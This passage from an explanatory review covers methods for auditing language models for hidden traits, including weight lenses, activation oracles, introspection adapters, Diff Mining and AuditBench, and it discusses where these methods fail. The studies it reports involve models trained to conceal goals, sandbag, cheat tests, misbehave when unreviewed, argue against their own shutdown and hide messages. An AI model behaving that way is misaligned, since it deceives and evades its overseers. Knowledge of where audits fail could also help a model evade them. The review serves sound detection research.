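| cat | 1 × (2, 4) + 0 × (1, 2) = (2, 4) | 4 + 16 = 20 |
| spoon | 0 × (2, 4) + 1 × (1, 2) = (1, 2) | 1 + 4 = 5 |

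For any input, this update adds some multiple of (2, 1) to the output. That direction is much closer to "cat" than to "spoon", so the lens would return "cat".

The score squares the push, so it doesn't depend on the sign of the push. Reversing the direction of "cat" to (−1, 0) also gives 20. A high score therefore shows that the training changed something about cats, but not whether it moved the model toward them or away from them.

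### How well the weight lens finds the trait

Amjith and colleagues trained 30 students of Qwen3-VL-8B on 100,000 number sequences, with five students for each of three animals and three colours. They then used the lens to rank 12,688 English words from the model's vocabulary. The student's own trait ranked first for 24 of the 30 students and in the top ten for all of them.

The misses were close in meaning to the right words. "Kitten" beat "cat" for all five cat students, and "turquoise" beat "teal" for one teal student. In the example above, a word with the direction (0.8, 0.6) would score 24.2 and beat "cat", because (2, 1) lies between the two words' directions and is slightly nearer to the new word's. An auditor can expect such near misses often, since related traits tend to increase together in students.

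When the researchers added 30 art styles and patterns to the list, the right name ranked first for seven of eight further students, including all five whose traits have multi-word names such as "stained glass" and "polka dots". The lens can therefore also find colours, styles and patterns, which hardly show in generated images.

For a harder comparison, the researchers tried other methods of picking out the trait. In one, they asked each student for its favourite and checked which of 30 answers had gained the most probability. In another, they compared the word directions with the student's constant vector, the average shift in its activations.

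| Method | Trait first among 30 answers | Trait in top ten of 12,688 words |
|---|---|---|
| Weight lens | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Answer probabilities, relative to the base model | 5 of 30 | – |
| Answer probabilities, relative to other students | 17 of 30 | – |
| Constant vector | 23 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Constant vector, relative to other students | 27 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

Answer probabilities are a poor way to identify the trait because related answers often gain more probability than the trait itself. The constant vector contains the trait, but when all English words are candidates, general words such as "awesome" rank highest. Comparing the student with students that have other traits removes most of this shared enthusiasm. The weight lens works without these other students, which an auditor with a single suspect model doesn't have.

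The lens loses a little accuracy at higher LoRA ranks. In tests on 12 students at each rank, it placed the trait first among the 30 answers for 10 students at rank 64 and 8 at rank 256, and always in the top three. Among all English words, it placed the trait in the top ten for all 12 students at rank 64 and 10 at rank 256. The formula would also work on the weight difference of a fully fine-tuned model, but the tests cover only LoRA updates. Most tests also used the same model, prompted teachers, and ten times the usual amount of number data, which may have made the traits easier to find.

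### When the student has no trait

The lens always ranks some word first, even for a student whose teacher had no preference. For these neutral students, the six traits ranked no better than chance, but an auditor who didn't know which words to expect could mistake the top-ranked word for a real preference.

To tell a meaningful winner from a meaningless one, Amjith and colleagues trained ten neutral students on numbers from an unprompted teacher. For every word, they computed how many standard deviations the suspect's score lies above the neutral students' average:

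*z*(word) = [ *s*(word) − average neutral score ] / standard deviation of neutral scores

The suspect's highest *z* over all words is its detection score. On 54 students with a trait and the ten without, this gave an AUC of 1.000 with the English words as candidates and 0.998 with the 30 answers. In the first case, every student with a trait scored above every neutral one. (When scoring a neutral student, the researchers left it out of the average.)

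There were only ten controls, and they came from the same base model and training recipe as the suspects. Getting such closely matched controls is the main practical obstacle for other auditors. An auditor can rank the words using only the base model and the LoRA update, without the training data or running the student. But to judge whether the top word means anything, the auditor also needs neutral students, and training good ones requires knowing roughly how the suspect was made. A neutral student trained on numbers would be a poor control for a model trained on medical conversations, whose update would probably favour medical words simply because of the topic.

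### Reading love and hate from the weights

A student model's answers may not show whether its teacher was told to love or hate cats, but its weights reveal more. Amjith and colleagues applied the lens to 19 students of teachers that hated owls, cats or crimson. Words such as "coward" and "stressful" ranked highest. The hated thing was never in the top ten, and its median rank was 1,033. In the 19 matching students of loving teachers, the loved thing was always in the top three.

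An auditor using the standard lens to look for animals would miss every student with a hateful teacher. Two attempted remedies both use all 36 layers and rescale each matrix's contribution so that none can dominate.

The first was to rank whole phrases. Each of 30 names appeared alone, after "love" and after "hate", which made 90 candidates. The correct phrase, such as "hate owl", ranked first for 11 of the 19 students of hating teachers, and the correct "love" phrase ranked first for 12 of the other 19 students. For 18 of the 19 students of hating teachers, "hate" with the right name scored higher than both "love" with that name and the name alone.

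The other remedy was to remove words one at a time. It used the version of the lens that ranks "disgusting" first for all 19 students with hating teachers, but for none of the students with loving teachers and none of the neutral students. The researchers subtracted the direction of "disgusting" from all the other words' directions and ranked the words again, which put "owl" first in one owl student. With up to 20 such removals, the hated thing came first at some point for 10 of the 19 students, and none of the three names ever came first for a neutral student.

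Two of the three students of the cat-hating teacher almost never named a cat when asked which animal they hated, yet "disgusting" led the list for all three. The teacher's attitude apparently affected their weights without showing in their answers. Students seem to inherit both the target of the hatred and a generally hostile tone, which is easier to see. The teacher's prompt asked for hatred in every answer, so the tone alone could explain "disgusting". But a hostile tone alone would raise "hate dog" along with "hate cat", and in most cases the correct phrase ranked above those for all the other animals or colours.

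### Training a model to read activations

Unlike the weight lens, which can return only words from its list, an activation oracle can return a sentence. It is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples. Depending on the example, the oracle had to answer questions about the system prompt behind the activations, say whether a statement was true or a review positive, or predict the words just before or after the ones the activations came from.

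The question contains a placeholder token for each activation vector *v*. After an early layer, the program changes the oracle's own activation *h* at the placeholder to

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

so that the added part always has the same length as *h*. This lets the oracle accept vectors from many sources, including differences between two models, although it never trained on any differences.

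Karvonen and colleagues tested this on six models they fine-tuned on bad medical advice, reckless sports tips or risky financial advice. They made half of the training data ordinary chat to avoid the exaggerated traces that Minder and colleagues describe. They put the activation differences into an oracle with the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" and passed its replies to an auditing agent. The agent averaged about 2 on the same five-point scale, where a 2 for these models means that it identified the subject of the training. The Activation Difference Lens did about equally well, and both methods did slightly better than auditing through chat alone.

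That is a modest result for a model trained on a million examples, but higher grades may not have been attainable, because they required the agent to notice a general misalignment that most of these models did not have. The oracle's practical advantage is that it needs no tuning, while the Activation Difference Lens requires a search for a steering strength for every model.

The oracle is also better at uncovering secrets that a model has learned to keep than other methods that read activations. When tested on 20 models that each hinted at a secret word without ever writing it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. The researchers also fine-tuned models on invented biographies and gave the oracle only the activations for a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva". For the open models, it gave the right favourite food,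 sport or country about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without oracle training.

The method's main risk is wrong answers. Karvonen and colleagues write that the oracle often guesses incorrectly, and that it answers even when its confidence is low because it wasn't trained to express doubt. Rescaling makes this worse for an audit, because a difference of length 0.05 in an arbitrary direction goes in at the same strength as a difference of length 5 that represents a love of cats. Even if the student has no trait, the oracle receives a full-sized vector and a question that assumes there is something to describe. The researchers' main tests don't include a student without a trait, or one trained on number sequences, so the false-alarm rate for inherited preferences is unknown.

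Training an oracle for a model of 8 billion parameters takes about ten hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor. The auditor needs only one oracle for each base model and can use it on any model fine-tuned from that base, given access to the activations.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, avoid extracting activations at all. They train a LoRA adapter that an auditor can add to a fine-tuned model to make it describe its own fine-tuning. If Δ*W*ᵢ is the weight change of the *i*-th training model and *y*ᵢ a correct description of it, the adapter *A* minimises

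average over *i* of −log P(*y*ᵢ given the question, with weights *W* + Δ*W*ᵢ + *A*)

The question never changes, so the adapter can answer correctly only by making use of Δ*W*ᵢ.

To get enough labelled weight changes, the researchers made 4,760 with rank-1 LoRA. Each gave the model a favourite topic that it brought up only after a trigger. For example, one model worked basketball into its answers when the user's message began with "Your SEP code is 432". The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on the remaining 100, whose topics it had never seen. A language model graded the answers to "What topic were you trained on?" from 1 to 5.

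| Method | Average grade on Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 1.21 |
| Guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 |
| Asking it with the adapter added | 4.76 |

The adapter did about as well as an auditor who knew the trigger and could use it in 20 questions. It still worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code (4.66, or 4.58 with the character at a random place in the message), so it hadn't just learned to recognise one kind of trigger. It also worked on higher-rank LoRA updates. With full fine-tuning, it did well on a Gemma model of the same size but less well on Qwen.

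These results are much better than the oracle's, and the topics were hidden from any auditor who only chats with the model. But the adapter had been trained on thousands of models built the same way as the test models. Goel and colleagues also trained a second adapter to recover the headline behind 100 news stories on which a model had been fine-tuned. It averaged 4.22 on Qwen3-4B. They then swapped the two adapters to test each without the advantage of matched training. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models, barely better than asking without an adapter.

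An inherited preference could fall on either side of this divide. It resembles the hidden topics because it is a fondness for one thing, but the topic models trained on text that openly discussed the topic after the trigger, whereas a number-trained student gets its preference from digits. The researchers did not test the adapter on such students. An auditor could train a new adapter on thousands of them, which would be expensive, or hope that the existing one works on them.

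The adapter also does not reveal when a trait appears. The researchers trained a version to name the three-digit trigger, but it identified the trigger for none of the 100 test models on any of the five base models they tried. They speculate that naming a topic only requires setting off some form of the behaviour, while naming the trigger requires working backwards through the circuit that detects it. The preference for wolves, for example, showed under one system prompt and vanished under another, so even an adapter that correctly identified it might not reveal which prompt brings it out.

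All 4,760 models used in training had a topic, so the adapter was never trained to answer "nothing in particular." It will probably name a topic even for a student without a trait, and that answer will sound as plausible as a correct one. An auditor can first run the adapter on a few neutral students to see which topics it names for them. The auditor can also treat the adapter's answer as a guess and check it with the weight lens, which doesn't depend on a model's learned descriptions of itself.

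## Bringing a hidden preference out in the model's outputs

A student model that prefers owls gives slightly different next-token probabilities from its base model, even when it explains how to boil an egg. The explanation will probably still look ordinary. An auditor can try to amplify the difference in probabilities, count it or train the model to describe it.

### Amplifying the difference with a small adapter

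*Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) studies models that reveal a preference only when someone asks about the relevant subject. The researchers made these models from Llama-3.2-3B with a variant of the number experiment. The teacher's prompt was "If asked what your favorite animal is, always answer owl", or a similar instruction about Fanta as a favourite soda. The student continued number sequences, and at each step training moved the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

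During training, the researchers tracked how often the student named the target in answers to 50 questions about that kind of preference, and how often in answers to 60 questions on other subjects. The first rate rose earlier than the second. They stopped training in between, at step 24 for owls and step 36 for Fanta, when the student had the preference but didn't yet show it in unrelated answers.

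The auditor has this suspected model and its base model. Distill to Detect leaves the base model's weights unchanged and adds a cartridge, a small set of trainable numbers that works like a prompt. In a transformer, each prompt token has a key and a value at every layer. The key determines how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value is what they receive from it. A prompt affects the reply only through these keys and values. The cartridge supplies them directly for 16 virtual tokens, which have no corresponding text.

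The soft prompt in SALVE is similar, but it sets only the embeddings at the start of the network and learns from a dataset, whereas the cartridge learns from the suspected model. Gradient descent adjusts the cartridge on 5,000 ordinary instructions to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the suspected model's predictions and those of the base model with the cartridge. The cartridge is too small to copy everything, so it keeps mainly what recurs across many prompts. This helps the auditor, because the preference would be just as hard to find in a perfect copy.

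To see how this can make a preference more visible, suppose fine-tuning has changed the logits of two tokens on two prompts, and each change is the sum of a consistent part and a remainder.

| Prompt | Token | Total change | Consistent part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name your favourite animal | owl | +4.8 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Name your favourite animal | comma | +0.4 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| Tell me a joke | owl | +0.4 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
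| Tell me a joke | comma | +4.2 | +1.0 | +3.2 |

The consistent part follows one pattern on both prompts, raising "owl" twice as much as the comma. An adapter with room for only one pattern has to leave something out. Omitting the remainder gives a squared error of

0.8² + 1.6² + 1.6² + 3.2² = 16

while omitting the consistent part gives 4² + 2² + 2² + 1² = 25. The adapter therefore keeps the consistent part. In the joke, the change for "owl" goes from +0.4 to +2.0, so "owl" becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to a token whose logit doesn't change, instead of 1.5 times. The answer to the animal question hardly suffers.

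In a real model, the remainder consists of many small patterns, and the calculation gives more weight to tokens that are likely under the base model. Talaei and colleagues prove that compression strengthens the preference on unrelated prompts if the adapter keeps the preference and the patterns it discards were, on balance, weakening it.

Their measurements support the first condition better than the second. In the owl model, the eight largest patterns contain 86% of the change in four owl-related tokens but only 51% of the total variation. The preference is unusually concentrated in those patterns, but discarding the others did not strengthen it, since that would have put the 86% figure above 100%.

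### What the auditing agents found

Talaei and colleagues used Petri, an auditing program in which one language model questions another, to test whether the preference had become easier to find. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the auditor in 30 separate sessions per model. It asked short questions such as "Name something you like" and reset the conversation after each one. A session counted as a success only if the auditor named owls or Fanta, so "seems to like animals" was a failure. The researchers repeated the test with the investigator agent from AuditBench, a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours.

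| Model under audit | Owl, Petri | Owl, AuditBench agent | Fanta, Petri | Fanta, AuditBench agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected model | 37% | 13% | 33% | 17% |
| Base model with cartridge | 70% | 30% | 100% | 67% |
| Base model with LoRA | 10% | 6% | 47% | 20% |
| Base model after full training | 17% | 11% | 47% | 40% |

All three copies learned the preference. The suspected model named Fanta in 50% of its answers about sodas, and the copies did so in 70% (LoRA), 74% (full training) and 80% (cartridge). LoRA and full training failed when the auditor asked open questions. Talaei and colleagues argue that the larger adapters also had enough capacity to learn not to mention Fanta on other subjects, as the suspected model does.

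Size can't be the whole explanation, though. When they reduced the LoRA rank to between 1 and 8, Petri still found the Fanta preference in only 33% to 40% of sessions. Their other explanation, which seems more important, is that the preference came from a prompt, and a cartridge has the same form as a prompt's effect. If the cartridge is at least as long as the teacher's prompt, that prompt's keys and values are a nearly perfect solution, and LoRA has no equally simple one.

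The cartridge doesn't have to match the teacher's prompt exactly. When the prompt was a 272-token description of an owl that never used the word "owl", a 16-token cartridge still raised Petri's success rate from 27% to 97%. With shorter descriptions of owls and Fanta that also left out the names, the success rate was 100%.

The method's main limitation is that it also relies on this shared form. Talaei and colleagues write that poisoned data, backdoors and direct edits to the weights may spread a preference over many patterns, in which case a small adapter might not bring it out. All of their suspected models had prompted teachers. SALVE, which also searches for something like a prompt, did much worse when the teacher was steered rather than prompted, so this method might too.

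On Qwen3-4B, the cartridge raised Petri's success rate from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta, but Petri still missed the preference in more than half of the sessions. The researchers also continued training an owl model on school mathematics with reinforcement learning. Its mathematics accuracy rose from 68.5% to 78.5%, while its preference for owls barely changed (94% before and 92% after). With a cartridge, Petri found the preference in 93% of sessions, down from 100% before the extra training. This was an easier case than the owl model in the table, for which Petri's success rate with the cartridge was only 70%.

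An auditor can use this method without suspecting owls in particular. But Petri's instructions said that the model had a hidden preference, and two of the five versions listed animals, drinks and brands among its possible subjects. The comparison between models is still fair, because Petri used the same instructions for every model in the table. An auditor who didn't know what kind of flaw to look for would probably succeed less often.

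It is also unclear how often the method would bring out a preference the model doesn't have, because Talaei and colleagues report no results for a cartridge trained on a model without one. In about a quarter of Petri's sessions, on both owl and Fanta models, the auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy that nobody had put there. A preference that turns up in every session stands out against that rate, but one that turns up in 37% barely does. Talaei and colleagues recommend trying cartridges of 4 to 64 tokens and using the highest detection rate, which would also give false findings more chances to appear.

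### Counting the tokens that fine-tuning favours

The cartridge requires the base model's weights and a training run. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use only the logits of the two models on the same text. Their simplest method has four steps:

1. Take 1,000 web texts and keep the first 30 tokens of each, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, subtract the base model's logit for every token in the vocabulary from the fine-tuned model's.
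3. List the 100 tokens with the largest increases at that position.
4. Rank the tokens by how many of these lists they appear in.

This method can reveal tokens that the model would almost never write. In a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. That increase makes the word about 19 times as likely relative to a token whose logit didn't change. In a sentence about trains, "cake" would still be too unlikely for someone reading the output to see it. A less relevant token, "Applied", rose at 20,179 positions, by only 0.67 on average. Because small increases are common, the method ranks tokens by how often their logits are among those that rise the most.

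The method also worked on a student model that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences. The token most often on the list was "cats", which appeared at 11.7% of positions. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a random token would appear at about 0.07%. Of the 20 highest-ranked tokens, 13 relate to cats or pets.

But the second-ranked token, at 11.4%, is ";base", a fragment of computer code. A high rank therefore isn't evidence of a preference, and an auditor has to look for several tokens with a common theme. Kocher and colleagues give no list for a student whose teacher had no preference, so it is hard to judge how often an apparent theme would appear by chance.

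Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens in small Qwen models that had learned the false baking facts from documents mixed with varying amounts of ordinary text. This held for every mixture tested, and an agent with access to Diff Mining's tokens described the fine-tuning better. However, the comparison covered only one subject and used the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, although Patchscope had worked better in the original tests.

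A harder test of Diff Mining used a Llama-3.3-70B model that other researchers had trained for an auditing game. They had taught it 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal them. One of these beliefs is that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, though which beliefs it found depended on the text used.

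| Text given to both models | Tokens near the top | Related belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | "Kotlin", "chocolate" | They penalise a feature of the Kotlin programming language; they favour chocolate in recipes |
| Reasoning in several languages | "color", "gold", "verde" | They favour Spanish answers that contain a colour |
| School mathematics | "odds", "probability" | They favour probabilities written as odds |

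The colour words appear only when the text creates a situation in which the belief matters. An auditor can use Diff Mining without suspecting a topic, but a poor choice of text can hide a trait, so a varied collection is safest. For an inherited preference, the system prompt from the student's training may also matter.

"At least a third" overstates what the method gives an auditor, because Kocher and colleagues already had a list of beliefs to match the tokens against. "Kotlin" reveals the subject of a belief but not its content, and tokens such as "math" and "Tech" reveal even less. Some tokens are misleading. Mixing ordinary web text into the baking models' training often moved pornographic words up the rankings, perhaps because earlier training had suppressed them. The rankings are useful for deciding what to ask next, as the researchers recommend.

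When a model has learned about several subjects, the ranking mixes their tokens together, so Kocher and colleagues also tried grouping tokens that rise at the same positions. In a model trained on false claims about both cakes and code comments, this separated baking tokens from programming tokens. Another group consisted of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings in the training documents.

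The method requires little access to the models because it uses only the order of the logit differences. Log probabilities from an online service would also work, provided that the two models share a vocabulary. However, such services often return only the few most likely tokens, and the informative tokens tend to rank much lower.

### Training one adapter to describe many models

An auditor still has to interpret a rising logit for "chocolate" or a model's repeated mentions of owls. Goel and colleagues trained adapters that make a fine-tuned model describe what it learned, but each adapter worked only on models built like those it was trained on. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to overcome this limitation with larger models and more varied training.

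They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.3-70B in eight categories and paired each copy with a written description of its behaviour. One copy introduces mistakes only when asked to correct spelling, and another plays down the risk of fire. The main adapter was trained on six of the categories, which contain almost 600 copies. Like Goel and colleagues' adapters, it learns to produce each copy's description when added to that copy.

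To discourage plausible but wrong answers, the researchers had the adapter describe models they had kept out of its training. Another language model scored these descriptions from 1 to 10. The researchers then used DPO to make the adapter more likely to produce descriptions that scored at least 7 than ones that scored at least two points lower. They also paired correct descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. This stage made the adapter's descriptions more accurate for both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of model.

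On AuditBench, whose 56 models were all trained not to admit their hidden behaviour, an investigator agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Success required only one correct guess out of ten. The next-best tool reached 53%, and the best tool that uses a model's internals reached 44%. When the researchers questioned the models directly with the adapter added, 50 of the 56 gave a correct description at least once, but an auditor would not know which of the answers was correct.

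Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on the Llama model with 52 false beliefs. In response to 100 general questions, the model stated 16 of the beliefs with the adapter and 2 without it. Diff Mining found related tokens for a similar share of the beliefs, but a stated belief is far more useful than a related token such as "chocolate". Even with the adapter, the model never revealed that the purpose behind the beliefs was to get high scores from reward models.

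In another test, nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally in plain language. The researchers collected many of the adapter's answers and had a language model reduce them to a list of five likely behaviours. For seven of the nine models, at least one of five attempts produced a list that included compliance with harmful requests, and the average success rate was 57.8%. The adapter didn't mention the cipher. Like Goel and colleagues' adapters, it described the behaviour better than the conditions that triggered it.

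### False reports and the limits of self-description

Shenoy and colleagues found that the adapter also tends to attribute behaviours from its own training set to models that lack them, especially the base model. For example, one version of the adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its answers about two models trained to underperform, and in 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models without this behaviour.

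The higher rate is some evidence, but a single report provides little. Many of the reports also falsely claimed that the model answers certain questions correctly only when given a password, which was true of the underperforming models in the adapter's training but not of the two under test. The researchers had no harmless Llama models to use as controls, and they acknowledge that the two models might share some unrelated feature with the models used in training.

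Making the adapter less likely to report harmful behaviour can also make it miss real cases. It correctly described one group of misaligned AuditBench models 40.5% of the time, but 25.6% when its training included models with harmless roles, such as a safety-minded medical expert. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the many examples of harmless behaviour made the adapter less likely to predict harmful behaviour.

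Accuracy depends heavily on model size. For unseen behaviours in familiar categories, it rose from 37.7% on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% on one with 14 billion. Adding categories also helped, but with the 14-billion-parameter model the rate of correct reports on AuditBench never rose much above 10%. Most research on inherited preferences uses models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the results on the 70-billion-parameter Llama may not apply to models of that size.

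An auditor doesn't need to suspect a particular topic, but does need an adapter made for the right base model, and making one takes hundreds of fine-tuned copies of that model. If the original base model isn't available, the auditor could make the copies from the suspected model itself. Shenoy and colleagues tried this on two models, each with a hidden behaviour. With an adapter trained this way, 8% and 10% of the models' answers described the behaviour, compared with 22% and 26% with an adapter trained on copies of the original base model. Without an adapter, none did.

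Even a very small adapter can work. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, a rank-1 LoRA in a single layer did 68.9% as well as a rank-16 LoRA in every layer. Shenoy and colleagues take this to mean that the model already contains the information and the adapter only has to bring it out. If they are right, an adapter might work on students that learned a preference from numbers. But they did not test this, and they trained the adapter on copies that had learned from examples that showed the behaviour.

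### Testing a suspicion by training a few weights

When one of these methods, or a rumour, suggests that a model has a particular behaviour, ordinary questions may not confirm or rule it out if the behaviour appears only in unusual circumstances. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes teaching the behaviour to the suspected model and measuring how easily it learns. A model that already has the behaviour should need only a small change to show it more widely, while another model would have to learn it from scratch.

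They fine-tune the model on a few hundred blatant examples but update only a randomly chosen share *p* of the trainable weights. A language model then scores how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts. To allow for behaviours that are simply harder to learn, they compute

*R*(*p*) = (score after training a share *p* of the weights) / (score after training all of them)

A value near 1 means the restriction hardly mattered. *R* has no meaning by itself, so the auditor compares it with its value for other models or other behaviours. The auditor also has to find the right share by trial and error, because no model learns anything if the share is too small, and every model learns the behaviour if it is too large.

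Kane and colleagues trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. One copy, for instance, ignored obvious risks to the user, and another argued against its own shutdown. Five control models saw the same prompts and always behaved well. Ten attempts to make the models reveal their behaviour failed to distinguish the two groups. But when the researchers trained only 5% of the weights on 450 examples, without any mention of missing reviews, every misbehaving model then showed its behaviour more strongly than its control.

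They then trained each of the five models on all five behaviours. With 5% of the weights, four of them learned their own behaviour almost as well as with all of the weights, but not the other behaviours. The fifth model's behaviour was laziness, which meant completing only part of a list. No model learned this behaviour easily, not even the fifth, so a low result doesn't show that a model lacks a behaviour.

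The examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. Kane and colleagues used seven AuditBench models and, for each, 200 examples of a related behaviour. For a model sceptical of AI regulation, they used examples of dismissing safety checks inside AI companies. Training 10% to 20% of the LoRA weights separated all seven models most clearly from the original Qwen3-14B.

That is a weaker test than seven successes out of seven suggests. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept the seven that clearly showed their behaviour on prompts designed to trigger it. The original Qwen3-14B also had none of the extra training that these models had received, so some of the difference could come from that training in general rather than from the hidden behaviour. A comparison with AuditBench models that hide other behaviours would help rule this out.

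The researchers also tested behaviours that nobody had deliberately planted. Gemma-3-27B can express apparent distress after several turns of conversation. Training 15% to 25% of the LoRA weights was enough for it to learn to do so from single questions, but not enough for similar-sized Qwen and OLMo models to reach the level of distress they showed after training all the LoRA weights. In another comparison, 5% was enough for Gemma to learn to express distress, but not to answer in Greek or fill its replies with references to birds. The share Gemma needed differed between the two comparisons, which is another reason not to use a fixed threshold.

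Qwen3.6-35B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of the weights, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour, compared with 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that cause the false claims but none that cause the other two behaviours. However, developers train models not to abuse users or recommend drugs, which may make those behaviours harder to teach regardless of whether the model already has them.

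For inherited preferences, the method is useful only to an auditor who already suspects a particular one. If Diff Mining returns words about cats, the auditor could train the student and a neutral control on a few hundred answers that praise cats, and see which changes more readily. Nobody appears to have tried this on a student trained on numbers. Animal preferences could be difficult to test this way, because the base model already names popular animals fairly often and might learn to praise them just as quickly as the student. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour. An auditor also can't tell from a positive result which prompt brings the behaviour out.

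## How far the audits can be trusted

Most of the researchers who tested these methods knew which trait they had planted. That knowledge can influence which settings they try and which words they count as relevant, even if they try to be fair. In a blind test, one group plants the trait and another has to find it without knowing what it is.

### Auditing games

Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a blind test of this kind, which they call an auditing game. They trained a language model to do whatever reward models score highly and to keep that goal secret. Three of four teams of human auditors identified the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

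Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and a team that knows the answer can't repeat the audit, but researchers can run language-model agents on it as often as they like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the same hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had also used this audit while developing the agent.

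*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which auditors tried to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The game had ten models and one team of auditors, too few to establish a detection rate. Some methods looked promising only after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were underperforming. The researchers warn that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked without that knowledge.

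The same warning applies to most of the evidence on inherited preferences. Talaei and colleagues came closer to a blind test, although their agents were searching specifically for a preference.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on many hidden behaviours instead of one. They planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama-3.3-70B in two ways, then used one of two kinds of further training to make the model less likely to admit the behaviour. Using every combination gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

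Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, show in many replies, while others appear only in particular situations. One model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its text, but only when it seems to be writing training data.

The researchers' first way of planting a behaviour was to train the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which show the behaviour. Their second was to train it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

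The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if one of them was right. It ran 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools. The table gives the results for some of these sets.

| Tools in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations that Petri had held with the model | 30.9% |
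| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Prefilling, in large batches | 51.6% |
| User sampling, in large batches | 53.2% |
| Text completion, in large batches | 58.0% |

In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and in text completion it continues plain text outside any conversation. When the agent had to write every input itself, these three tools did no better than chat alone. The higher figures come from versions in which a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once.

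The best of these tools did about as well as the introspection adapter, so the adapter's lead over existing tools may be smaller than Shenoy and colleagues found in their comparison.

Success rates varied widely between models. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had trained on documents and had the weaker training against admissions. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had trained on conversations and had the stronger training. On this group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or change activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the hardest.

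Text completion in large batches succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents, probably because such a model readily writes more documents of the same kind. A student trained on number sequences would presumably write more numbers, from which an auditor could learn what the training data looked like, but not that the student prefers owls. None of the 56 models acquired its behaviour from unrelated data, so the success rates may not hold for inherited preferences.

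Some failures may also be due to the test models, since nearly half of the smaller Qwen versions that Kane and colleagues screened didn't clearly show their behaviour. This is less of a concern for the Llama models in the main results, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

### From evidence to a correct answer

A tool can produce good evidence without making the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One cause is that the agent ignores the tool. In two thirds of the runs where the simple version of text completion was available, the agent never used it.

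A tool can also distract the agent. When the agent had Petri's summaries to read, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of these runs it followed up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that it almost never raised otherwise. The summaries helped it find a tendency to defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone), but it found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have.

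Even when the agent reads the right evidence, it may not guess what it means. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passes only the given tests. When auditing this model, the agent received the output of a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into components that people can label. Some labels referred to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The same tool did help with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, raising the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16.

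Many results on inherited preferences cover only the first part of this process. When "owl" is among the weight lens's top ten words, an auditor still has to pick it out and confirm it by questioning the student. The gap may also depend on the auditor. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by 2026 standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow with more capable agents.

AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms. All 56 models have a behaviour to find, and the agent has to submit ten guesses even when it has found nothing. An agent could therefore score well and still report a hidden behaviour in every harmless model.

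### How closely planted traits resemble real ones

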